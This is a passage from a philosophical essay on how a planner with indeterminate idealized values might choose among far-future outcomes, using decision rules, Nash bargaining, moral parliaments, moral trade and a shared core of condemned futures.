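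In one version of his theory, Williams interprets permission modestly. Alpha may not be determinately rational when he invests, but anyone who called him irrational would be taking a side on a question that nothing settles. Similarly, anyone who condemned Ines for choosing the happy drift would be siding with two of her selves against the third. A critic would have a stronger case if Ines chose mass misery.

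Ines also has reason to keep thinking even when she is permitted to choose either future. Elson kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding one that seemed best, because a mistake would have been expensive, but he wouldn't spend as long choosing a banana. Ines has much more at stake, and she rarely knows whether her selves would really disagree or she has misjudged what one of them would say.

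### Hare's puzzle

Most decisions about the far future are gambles, and a rule can assess a gamble as a whole or one outcome at a time. Caspar Hare's puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010) shows that these methods can conflict. Suppose Ines must choose between two policies whose results depend on a fair coin. Policy 2 swaps policy 1's heads and tails results and adds a benefit worth 5 points to every self. The scores are for Happiness, Plural goods and Continuity, in that order.

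| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guarded: 40, 70, 90 | Happy drift: 90, 60, 20 | 65, 65, 55 |
| 2 | Happy drift plus 5: 95, 65, 25 | Guarded plus 5: 45, 75, 95 | 70, 70, 60 |

Policy 2 isn't determinately better whichever way the coin lands, because two selves prefer the guarded future if it lands heads, and the Happiness self prefers the drift if it lands tails. Yet before the toss, every self expects 5 more points from policy 2. Maximality and Caprice both forbid policy 1 if Ines applies them to expected scores, but permit it if she applies them separately to heads and to tails.

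Bales and colleagues defend a principle that permits policy 1. They call an action *competitive* if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's in every possible state of the world, and they hold that a competitive action is always permissible. Schoenfield (2014) defends a similar constraint in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*. Decision rules are supposed to help people get better outcomes, so if Ines can be certain that policy 2 won't turn out better, it is hard to see why she must choose it. She also knows that she would have no preference between the results once she had seen the coin, and it seems reasonable to adopt that better-informed attitude now.

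Hare gave arguments on both sides but leaned towards the view that choosing the sweetened option is required. One of his arguments starts with a simpler case. Suppose policy 1 is going ahead anyway, and Ines can add 5 points to whichever future comes about. She obviously should, and doing so would give her the same even chance of each improved future that policy 2 offers. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, she must choose policy 2 as well.

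Bales and colleagues reply that adding the 5 points is obviously right because it gives a better result whichever way the coin lands, and policy 2 doesn't. They also point out that uneven odds matter in the puzzle but not in the simpler case. With Ines's scores, policy 2 is determinately better only when the chance of heads is between 45 and about 54 per cent. Outside that range, one policy makes the drift noticeably more likely than the other, and her earlier disagreement about the drift returns. A defender of policy 2 can accept this, since the argument only covers policies that offer the same chances of each kind of future.

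Hare's other argument is that the sweetening is a reason to choose policy 2 and nothing counts in favour of policy 1. Bales and colleagues answer with an example involving two boxes. If a coin landed heads, the right box holds a voucher for formal clothes and a suit, and the left holds a voucher for casual clothes and a suit. If it landed tails, the right box holds only the casual voucher and the left only the formal one. Each box offers the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, but the right box also contains a dollar, which seems to settle the choice in its favour. But someone who would love to have both casual clothes and a suit should take the left box, because only that box could contain both. Adding up reasons separately is therefore unreliable when goods affect one another's value. The 5 points in Ines's case already measure the improvement to the whole future, so this objection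 doesn't undermine her selves' agreement.

A more recent argument, from Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), splits the step from policy 1 to policy 2 into two parts. It uses an intermediate policy that reverses policy 1's results but adds no sweetening. Policy 2 is better than this intermediate policy because it gives 5 more points on both heads and tails. So if Ines is indifferent between policy 1 and the intermediate policy, and her preferences are transitive, she must prefer policy 2 to policy 1.

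To show that she should be indifferent, they use a third outcome that is clearly worse than both of the others. Mass misery will do for Ines. Suppose three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guarded | Drift | Misery |
| B | Misery | Drift | Guarded |
| C | Drift | Misery | Guarded |
| D | Drift | Guarded | Misery |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping misery and a better future between two equally likely states. Ines can compare those outcomes, so she shouldn't care which state brings which. By transitivity, she is indifferent between A and D. Both bring misery in state 3, and by the *sure-thing principle* she can ignore a state in which two gambles give the same result. This leaves the unsweetened swap, a choice between the guarded future in state 1 with the drift in state 2, and the reverse.

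Francis and Gustafsson also deny that Ines may always adopt the attitude she would have after the toss. If one bet pays a prize on heads and another pays the same prize on tails, she would prefer one of them once she knew how the coin had landed, but she should be indifferent beforehand.

The case for permitting policy 1 is weaker still if the problem is indeterminacy. Someone who thinks the guarded future and the drift are incomparable, or on a par, can say that policy 2 won't turn out better, but Ines can say only that it won't turn out *determinately* better. The Happiness self thinks policy 2 will be better by 55 points on heads and worse by 45 on tails. The Continuity self thinks it will be worse by 65 on heads and better by 75 on tails, and the Plural goods self thinks it will be worse by 5 on heads and better by 15 on tails. On every admissible idealization, policy 2 has an even chance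 of turning out better and the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so an idealizing subjectivist should choose it.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) argues against incomparability partly by appealing to *negative dominance*, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Indeterminacy lets Ines keep this principle, even though the blended future is determinately better than an even chance of the guarded future and the drift without being determinately better than either. Every self ranks the blend above one of the two, and they differ only about which, so the principle holds on each idealization.

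### A series of permitted steps

Ines's rules can permit each of two choices that together lead to a result all her selves regret. Suppose the settlement is heading for the slightly improved guarded future, which scores 45, 75 and 95. One council changes the schools and sets a course for the happy drift, which the Happiness self prefers. A century later, another council changes them back, as the other two selves would wish. By then the settlement has lost some of its old institutions and can reach only the original guarded future, which scores 40, 70 and 90. Maximality and Caprice permit both changes, but the settlement ends up 5 points lower on every scale than if it had left the schools alone.

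It could also go round again. If each round trip lowered the scores by another 5 points, both rules would still permit the fourteenth trip. The guarded future would then score −25, 5 and 25, and the Happiness self would rather humanity had died out. Economists call someone who can be led round like this, losing a little each time, a *money pump*. Maximin would have prevented the first step, because the drift's worst score is only 20. Maximin gives every future a single number, so it can't lead in a circle, but the number depends on scales Ines has no way to fix.

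One remedy is to choose a whole plan in advance. None of Ines's selves would recommend leaving and coming back, because the Happiness self wants to leave for good and the others want to stay. Caprice therefore forbids the round trip when it is applied to whole plans. But a plan that covered every situation the settlement might face would be impossibly long. Williams compares advising someone to adopt such a plan to telling them to hit a bullseye with a dart from twenty metres.

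Ines could instead let past choices limit later ones. In Williams's version, she keeps a scoreboard of admissible standards and crosses off any that conflict with what she has done. Leaving for the drift removes the Plural goods and Continuity selves, and the remaining self won't recommend going back. This prevents the loss, but it lets one arbitrary choice exclude two selves for as long as she uses the scoreboard. A lighter rule would forbid only options determinately worse than one she has already given up. Returning to the original guarded future would break that rule, because she gave up the improved version, but all three selves could still influence her other choices.

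Under any rule that relies on memory, what Ines may do depends on more than her present options. Two settlements could face the same choice between the drift and the original guarded future, yet only the one that had never had the option of the improved version would be permitted to choose the guarded future. Consistency over time may require this of someone whose values leave some options unranked, odd as it looks. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that a person with incomplete preferences can be rational over a series of choices, provided we don't assume too simple a link between what she prefers and what she may do.

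### Can successive generations use these remedies?

One person may be able to follow through on a decision just by making a plan and remembering it. A civilization needs its later members to carry out what earlier ones decided, and value drift can remove their reasons for doing so. A settlement's founding council could write a plan into a constitution that nobody can amend, but the resulting lock-in would make it very hard for the settlement to change its values, even to correct a mistake.

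Memory is easier to maintain, since archives can record the options that earlier councils gave up. But later councils also have to care about that record. Suppose the people of the drift come to share the outlook of the Continuity self. Returning to the guarded future would raise their score from 20 to 90. They may see no reason to forgo 70 points because their great-grandparents once had the chance of 95. A single person in that position can at least tell herself that she is the one who gave up the better option. Descendants' idealizations may also differ greatly from Ines's, so the round trip might be a loss by her standards without being a mistake by anyone else's.

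Ines can still partly protect herself without her descendants' cooperation by treating their choices as part of the gamble. If they have a chance *p* of returning to the original guarded future, the Happiness self expects 90 − 50*p* points from setting out for the drift and 45 from staying. The other two selves prefer to stay whatever *p* is. If *p* is above 90 per cent, leaving is determinately worse and maximality forbids it. At 50 per cent, maximality still permits leaving, although the settlement would then have an even chance of ending up somewhere that all three selves think is worse than where it started.

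Uncertainty about later generations also affects whether Ines should leave the decision to them. Adam Elga raised a problem of this kind for Williams's theory. Suppose that waiting brings a benefit worth 1 point on every scale, and that the next council is equally likely to choose the guarded future or the drift. The expected scores for waiting are then 66, 66 and 56. The Happiness self prefers choosing the drift now, which it scores at 90, and the other two prefer choosing the guarded future now, which they score at 70 and 90. Because waiting is not best on any idealization, under Caprice Ines must settle the matter at once, even though the next council could choose either future and have the extra point as well.

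Williams agrees that this is the wrong advice for a single person. In his most ambitious reply, he evaluates her options by each standard on the assumption that she will later act rationally by that same standard, and waiting then looks best by all of them. Ines can't make this assumption about people who haven't been born, because she has no reason to think that the next council will follow her Happiness self, or that it will follow her Continuity self. Maximality doesn't require the assumption. It permits Ines to leave the decision open because waiting isn't determinately worse than choosing either future now.

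## Bargaining between idealizations

Maximality often permits Ines to choose any of several futures. One proposal for narrowing the choice is that she imagine her idealized selves negotiating and do whatever they would agree to. Each self would accept less than its favourite future in return for concessions from the others.

The selves need an option to compromise on. Suppose the council could bring about a *divided future*, in which people on some worlds keep roughly present values while happy but alien people live on others. It scores 75 for Happiness, 68 for Plural goods and 65 for Continuity. Like the blended future, it is no self's first choice, but all three prefer it to a coin toss between the guarded future and the happy drift.

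### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to work out which bargain reasonable people would strike. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. The *Nash solution* is the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃)

Here u is a party's score for the option and d is its score at the disagreement point. No party has to accept an option that leaves it below d. If Ines's selves would end up with unconscious industry when they didn't agree, then d is 0 for Happiness, 5 for Plural goods and 10 for Continuity.

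| Future | Happiness gain | Plural goods gain | Continuity gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 40 | 65 | 80 | 208,000 |
| Happy drift | 90 | 55 | 10 | 49,500 |
| Divided | 75 | 63 | 55 | 259,875 |

The divided future has the largest product and the happy drift the smallest. One self loves the happy drift, but the Continuity self would gain only 10 from it, and one small factor makes the whole product small. The theory also allows lotteries. The best one gives about a 95 per cent chance of the divided future and a 5 per cent chance of the guarded one, but its product, about 260,000, is only slightly larger than the divided future's.

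The reason to multiply the gains is that Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. The result doesn't depend on the units of anyone's scores. No other available option would be better than the chosen one for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option the parties would have rejected anyway makes no difference.

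The condition about units matters most to Ines, because her selves have no common scale. Tripling the Continuity scores changed which future maximin selected. If she triples them here, including the score for disagreement, every product triples and the divided future still has the largest one.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies Nash's idea to someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. The theories are the parties, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it (the probability they give it), so a theory with a credence of 0.6 has more influence than one with 0.4. Splitting the first theory into two copies with a credence of 0.3 each doesn't increase its influence, since x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

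Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that a rival approach, averaging the theories' scores, was better. One of their reasons was that Nash's rule ranks a gamble and a sure compromise equally whenever both give every party the same expected score. If the divided future had scored 65, 65 and 55, as the coin toss does, the rule would have ranked dividing the worlds and tossing a coin for all of them equally. But people who want to split a donation between two causes are rarely just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. In a version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer judged bargaining clearly inferior.

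### Parties without probabilities

If Ines's values are indeterminate, she can't use credences as exponents, because there is no fact about which self is right, and so nothing for her to have credences about.

Giving every self the same exponent isn't neutral, because the result then depends on how she counts the selves. Suppose the Continuity self turns out to be two selves, one who cares most about preserving languages and one who cares most about preserving customs. Both score the futures as the Continuity self did, and the other selves' scores don't change. The Continuity gain now enters the product twice, so the guarded future beats the divided one by 16.6 million to 14.3 million. If lotteries are allowed, the chance of the divided future falls from 95 per cent to 26 per cent.

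Ines could merge selves whose scores are identical, but she would then have to decide how to treat selves whose scores differ by a single point. Supervaluation avoids this problem because it requires unanimity.

### What happens if the selves don't agree

People who bargain over a house know roughly what will happen if the sale falls through. Ines's selves never actually meet, so there is no fact about what happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this difficulty for moral theories and suggest several possible disagreement points, but they don't find one that is clearly right.

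One possibility is that a randomly chosen party decides. Two of Ines's three selves would pick the guarded future and the third the happy drift, so their expected scores are about 56.7, 66.7 and 66.7. The Continuity self now rejects the divided future, which gives it only 65. But a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the divided future and a 30 per cent chance of the guarded one scores 64.5, 68.6 and 72.5, so all three selves prefer it to letting a random party decide. The Nash solution is very close to this lottery.

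Another possibility is to give each party the lowest score that any option would give it. But then an option nobody wants can affect the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker choosing between three reasonable applications when a fourth arrives, proposing to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals in the hope of curing migraine. The fourth application shouldn't affect the choice among the other three. They therefore see a reason to ignore any option that is worse than another option for at least one party and better for none.

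The disagreement point could also be whatever will happen if the council does nothing. If the settlement is heading for the guarded future, the Plural goods and Continuity selves would lose from any change, so they refuse every deal. If it is heading for the happy drift, the Happiness self refuses instead.

| If the selves don't agree | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Unconscious industry | 95% divided, 5% guarded |
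| A random self decides | 68% divided, 32% guarded |
| Each gets its lowest score, counting mass misery | 75% divided, 25% guarded |
| Each gets its lowest score, ignoring options nobody wants | Divided |
| The settlement continues towards the guarded future | Guarded |
| The settlement continues towards the happy drift | Happy drift |

Including an eccentric self can do more damage in bargaining than under supervaluation, where it can only make verdicts indeterminate. The Growth self, who cares only about industrial use of matter, gives unconscious industry its highest score. If industry is also the disagreement point, the Growth self will refuse every deal, and the result will be unconscious industry, which the other three selves all rank below the guarded future.

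Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a disagreement point modelled on a market. They treat each theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. Each agent spends its share as it likes unless it can make a better deal. Someone torn between deworming programmes and soup kitchens would split her donations. If she were torn between a charity that increases births and one that prevents them, splitting would achieve nothing by either theory's standard, so both agents would agree to fund malaria nets. This works well for money, but it again relies on credences. Ines could give each self a third of the available worlds, but she would need a reason to think that a merely possible person is entitled to that share.

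### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates debate, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority.

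Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates in her parliament, 40 think only human welfare matters, 30 also count pigs but not clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is the first choice of few delegates but which none of them strongly opposes.

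A lottery sometimes picks an option with hardly any support. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord let the delegates believe there will be a lottery, but then choose the option with the most votes. One version of the market proposal similarly chooses whichever option the lottery would have been most likely to pick. For Ines, this would turn a 68 per cent chance of the divided future into a certainty. The Continuity self would then get 65, less than the 66.7 it expected without a deal.

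Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions, and suggest that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Someone also has to decide how many questions the theories should bargain over at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She finds two theories equally plausible, but they disagree on both questions. One gives far more weight to where the money goes, and the other to not killing. If Nash's rule settles the two questions separately, it recommends a coin toss for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If it settles them together, it follows each theory on the question to which that theory gives more weight, and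 the score is 9 out of a possible 10 under both.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that we should bargain over whatever plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so their proposal gives a sensible answer in her case. The proposal is less helpful for a council planning a civilization, because one with more staff could decide on larger plans and might reach a different bargain for that reason alone.

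### How much any bargain settles

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed one alternative to Nash's rule, based on the fraction of its greatest possible gain that each party receives. One version for several parties selects the option that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. With unconscious industry as the disagreement point, that option is a lottery with about a 79 per cent chance of the divided future, compared with 95 per cent under Nash's rule. The choice between the rules depends partly on whether the most a party could gain should affect what it gets, and Ines's selves may disagree about that too.

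Bargaining therefore also requires choices about the disagreement point, how to count selves, the agenda and the rule. Ines hoped to avoid choosing between her selves, but each of these choices can favour one self over another.

A defender could reply that many bargains are bad however Ines makes these choices. For example, no sensible rule would select the coin toss between the guarded future and the happy drift, since every self prefers the divided future to that coin toss. But maximality already forbids the coin toss for the same reason. Ines needed bargaining to help her choose among the guarded, happy and divided futures, and each of the three wins in some row of the table above. If she accepts only what every possible bargain supports, she still can't choose among them.

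She can do better if she has grounds for excluding some of the bargains. For example, she might deny that a future gains authority just because the settlement was heading for it. If she counts each self once, the divided future has at least a 68 per cent chance in every remaining row, and the happy drift has none. With unconscious industry as the disagreement point, she would have to split the Happiness self into eleven copies before the drift beat the divided future. This is a reason to favour the divided future, but it is only as good as her grounds for excluding the other bargains.

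Even a bargain that gave the same result on every set-up wouldn't make the divided future better than the guarded one. The Happiness self prefers the divided future, by 75 to 40, but the other two selves don't, so the comparison stays indeterminate and the bargain gives Ines at most a reasonable way to choose.

### Trade between real groups

Unlike Marta's two possible selves, Marta and Paul can bargain with each other. They might spend alternate years in the village and the city, and both would know what to expect if they failed to agree.

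Ord (2015, *Moral Trade*) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while her friend Paul cares about global poverty and eats meat because it is convenient. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he gives up meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead.

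These trades start from what each person would have done without them. Ord points out that moral uncertainty has no such default, and neither do Ines's indeterminate values. Real traders also get something in return for what they give up, but if Ines chooses the divided future, no actual Continuity self receives compensation for losing the guarded one.

Unlike imagined traders, real ones can break their promises. Victoria has to trust that Paul won't secretly eat meat, and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Moral trade can even encourage bad behaviour, if people start doing something harmful in the hope that others will offer them something to stop. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found that large majorities were open to such trades, even between opponents and supporters of abortion. People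 with stronger views were less willing, and the main practical worry was whether the other side could be trusted. Agreeing to a trade in a survey is easier than keeping a promise for years, but some large deals have gone ahead. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon.

Trade might matter much more in the far future. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will come to share the same values but think trade could still secure most of what many of them want. Suppose one group wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind, and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

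This works because the first group is easy to satisfy. Trade achieves less when each side wants to use every available resource in its own exact way. If a hedonist and a preference theorist divide 1,000 units equally, and each gets one point from every unit spent on her own favourite good, each scores 500. They can improve on this only if they find a *hybrid good* that both value, such as lives that are both blissful and full of satisfied preferences. If every unit spent on such lives gave each of them 0.9 points, spending all 1,000 units that way would give each a score of 900. Similar values don't always make trade easier. Two groups who want to fill the galaxy with temples to different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group of environmentalists.

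Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that trade will secure less value if a few people hold most of the power, or if a majority can ban things that only a minority values. The timing of a deal matters too, because people who mainly want ordinary comforts might settle for little today, but once they are rich they may want more and more of something that takes up whole galaxies. Contracts would also have to be enforceable, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make enforcement easier.

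They ask how much value trade would secure by the standard of the correct moral view. MacAskill notes that someone who rejects moral realism can substitute the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. For Ines this gives three standards, and a deal could do well by one and badly by another. The Continuity self scores the happy drift at only 22 per cent of its favourite future, whereas every self scores the divided future at 72 per cent or more of its own favourite. Looking for trades can therefore help her find futures that all her selves would consider fairly good, even if it doesn't tell her which is best.

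### Threats

The ability to make deals also makes extortion possible. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer. Either way, Bob is likely to think the world would have been better without her.

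Even if people rarely carried out such threats, the harm could cancel most of the value that trade creates. This is especially likely on views that give suffering more weight than happiness, or that total good and bad separately, with a low limit on each. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if nobody could make threats that destroy value, trade would probably secure most of the value except on views where value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

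Ines can forbid her imaginary selves to threaten one another. Without that rule, a self who didn't mind misery could win concessions by making mass misery the disagreement point. Real groups would need laws or other institutions to prevent threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these would be worth having even if they required considerable sacrifices, but they are not sure that groups with very different values would all agree to them or that they would last.

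## Whether divergent idealizations agree enough to condemn some futures

Groups that want to build very different worlds might still agree on what to prevent, and so might one person's idealized selves. Carlsmith, who doubts that any single idealization is privileged, thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would try to maximize the amount of helium in the universe. None of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. So it would be a mistake for him to spend his life torturing cats, even if those selves disagree about nearly everything he should do instead.

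The *shared core* is the set of verdicts on which all admissible idealizations agree. If Ines's shared core included a verdict against the worst futures, she could oppose them without first working out which future is best. But a future can be worse than an alternative without being worse than extinction. Her three original selves all rank mass misery below extinction, so they would give up the whole future to avoid it. None of them ranks unconscious industry below extinction, and they object to it only because the guarded future would be better.

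### Mass suffering

The most obvious candidate for the core is condemning a future in which vast numbers of people suffer against their will. Few people want such suffering for its own sake, but an idealized self could accept it for other reasons. She might think the sufferers deserve it, as many believers in hell have thought about the damned. She might hate suffering but accept it for the sake of some great achievement. The Growth self, who cares only about industry, wouldn't think the suffering was bad at all.

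Ines can get wider agreement by describing the future more narrowly. If the sufferers are innocent and their suffering achieves nothing, people who believe suffering can be deserved, or justified by what it achieves, can condemn that future too. But a narrower description fits fewer futures. A civilization that made its people miserable would probably do so for some purpose, such as cheap labour. Ines couldn't use agreement about pointless suffering to judge a civilization that relied on forced labour.

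Dissent may be more likely to come from indifference than from approval. The novel that turns its readers into egoists could leave Ines with no concern for anyone born long after her death, and this Egoist self would score all five futures at 0. Mass misery would then no longer be determinately worse than the guarded future, because one self wouldn't rank it lower. But the Egoist self wouldn't prefer misery either, and the others would hate it. Ines could reasonably adopt the economists' weaker standard, under which an indifferent self can't block a verdict that the others share. A self who doesn't care what happens has no complaint if Ines follows the selves who do. The weaker standard wouldn't help against the Growth self, who prefers mass misery to the guarded future.

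### A civilization with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how a thriving civilization could end up with no conscious beings without anyone intending it. Suppose people can run their minds on computers and connect parts of one mind to parts of another. Someone might hire one module to do her accounts, another to put her thoughts into words, and finally one to run her life according to her goals. More efficient competitors gradually displace people who still do all this themselves. Modules that follow a common standard work together most easily, so the economy may come to consist of structures quite unlike human minds, and perhaps none of them is conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares such a society to "a Disneyland with no children". He doesn't predict this outcome, but he sees no good reason to rule it out.

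Bostrom thinks this world would be worthless because nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth. In his view, replacing biological humans with machines wouldn't matter if the machines were conscious and their welfare counted. He points out that corporations and states are highly complex, yet we usually value them only for what they do for people. He also thinks that "most of us" would value an alien structure as complex as a human brain only if it could have conscious experiences.

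A shared core, however, requires every admissible self to agree. Carlsmith's galaxy-sized successor would dissent, because it preferred a probably unconscious world to one full of happy puppies. Less exotic selves might dissent too. For example, someone who valued mathematical discovery for its own sake could be glad that it continued after the mathematicians were gone.

Suppose one route of reflection would lead Ines to value complex activity for its own sake while still hating suffering. The table adds this Complexity self to the original three.

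| Future | Happiness | Plural goods | Continuity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 40 | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Unconscious industry | 0 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Mass misery | −80 | −70 | −40 | −50 |

It is no longer settled that unconscious industry is worse than the guarded future. The condemnation of misery still holds, because all four selves rank it below both other futures and below extinction.

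But selves that agree an outcome is terrible may still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. A gamble with a 44 per cent chance of mass misery and a 56 per cent chance of unconscious industry has an expected score of 31.2 for the Complexity self, slightly more than the 30 it gives the guarded future. So the wider panel doesn't condemn the gamble, even though the other selves' expected scores for it are all negative.

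In a second scenario, Bostrom imagines descendants who are conscious but do only repetitive work, with no humour, love, art or play. He calls their world radically impoverished, and the Plural goods self would agree. But he doesn't say the workers suffer. If competition favoured workers who enjoyed drudgery, the Happiness self might rank their world above the guarded future.

### Losing the ability to change course

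A civilization might also permanently lose the ability to reflect on its values and correct its mistakes. Ines's selves would probably disagree about whether to condemn this, even though they all reached their values by reflecting. The Plural goods self probably would, because it values knowledge and freedom. The Happiness self would object only if people became less happy, and the Continuity self might welcome an end to change.

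Other people might want to stop reflecting. Carlsmith imagines someone with little interest in the truth who would stop inquiring whenever possible and settle into comfortable falsehoods. Appealing to what this person would want if better informed assumes an idealization they reject, as it did with the sect that valued scripture above inquiry.

The three selves could still agree that the ability to change course is useful. Suppose a civilization without it were equally likely to be stuck with the guarded future, the happy drift or mass misery. The expected scores would be about 17 for Happiness, 20 for Plural goods and 23 for Continuity. If people could escape from misery and were then equally likely to end up in either of the other futures, the scores would rise to 65, 65 and 55.

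The two selves agree on this only because they agree about misery. If misery weren't possible, the Happiness self would rather fix the happy drift forever than leave descendants free to abandon it, and the Continuity self would rather fix the guarded future. The freedom to change course can also lead people into misery. In this example, if the other two futures remain equally likely, that freedom is an improvement only when it reduces the chance of misery below one in three.

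### Eccentrics who make no mistake

Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) gives a reason to doubt that reflection alone guarantees any shared core of values. Street is a constructivist about reasons. As Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, she thinks people have a reason to do something if their judgment that they have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. On this view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun would have conclusive reasons to torture them, and no further fact or argument would show him that he had made a mistake.

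Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, holds that some moral judgments are true from every possible standpoint, which would give all reflective agents a shared core. Street denies this and holds that humans share reasons only because they happen to have similar values and circumstances.

Her title refers to an example of Parfit's, in which a man cares about his pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would schedule agony for Tuesday to avoid milder pain on Wednesday. Street argues that this looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Perhaps he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals, and doesn't suffer from it in the usual way.

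*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that such a man isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't really suffer then. To test what he cares about, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday when he will be tricked into thinking it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't protect him. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as before.

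The same kind of question can show whether a self who accepts a future full of pain really disagrees with Ines. That self may expect the descendants to be detached from their pain, in which case she and Ines agree about suffering and differ only about whether that future contains any. But some eccentrics would accept the suffering even if nothing made it easier to bear. Calling them irrational doesn't help a subjectivist much, because the charge rests on an intuition they don't share. Their choice is a mistake by their own standards only if it conflicts with something else in their outlook.

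People can be eccentric about evidence as well. Street extends her constructivism to reasons for belief, and Guardo argues that this allows for someone like Shannon, who believes what the evidence makes likely, unless the belief would make her severely depressed. A self with Shannon's standards might never conclude that a future contained mass misery. Ines can exclude this self by requiring accurate beliefs, but she would then be relying on standards of evidence that Shannon coherently rejects.

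### Choosing the panel to fit the verdict

The main objection to the shared core is the one Ines faced over the Growth self. If we exclude selves because they would accept misery, we have assumed that idealized selves condemn misery instead of discovering that they do. Street's eccentrics make this objection harder to answer, because they have made no error that could give us an independent reason to exclude them.

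Philosophers similarly disagree about whether reflective equilibrium should begin only with judgments a person is confident about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joseph Raz's objection that low confidence makes a judgment likely to drop out during reflection, but is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. Excluding such judgments could make a distorted outlook worse. Someone with far-right commitments might still feel some attraction to equality and liberty, and excluding those weaker judgments would remove what might have changed her mind. If Ines excluded every self whose conclusions shocked her, she could protect her own errors in the same way.

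One reply is that Caligula doesn't belong on Ines's panel, which consists of people she could become by reflecting from her actual attitudes, not of everyone who could coherently exist. His starting point excludes him, whatever he concludes. Freivogel's simulations suggest that this restriction matters, because equilibria reached from a single starting point almost never conflicted on every sentence. The simulations don't show whether Ines's possible selves would all condemn misery.

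This reply limits the core to Ines, or to people who start out much as she does. Some real people enjoy cruelty, and a core for all humanity would have to take account of what they might become. The reply also doesn't exclude the Growth self if Ines could become her without making a mistake.

Sen points out that people can agree to condemn slavery without sharing an ideal of society. This suggests that someone can reject a terrible future without first describing the best one. But Sen starts from a given set of views and looks for what they have in common. His argument doesn't determine which possible selves belong in the set, so it doesn't answer the charge that she chose them to get the verdict she wanted.

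Ines does better to state her assumption openly. Mass misery is bad according to every idealization on which other people's involuntary suffering is still a great evil and nothing in the miserable future makes up for it. That is close to a truism, but it shows which of her present attitudes the verdict depends on. To condemn unconscious industry as well, she must assume that complex activity can't be worth more than conscious lives, and reflection seems more likely to change her mind about that. The circularity objection defeats the claim that reflection as such proves misery to be bad, but it is weaker against the claim that people who start with our attitudes would rarely come to accept misery through careful reflection.

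### Different routes to the same verdict

Ines's selves could all condemn a future for different reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped for a similar agreement, which he called an *overlapping consensus*, among citizens with incompatible moral and religious outlooks. They would all accept the same principles of justice, and each would be justified in doing so from within her own outlook. Rawls argued that such a consensus was possible but didn't try to show that it was likely.

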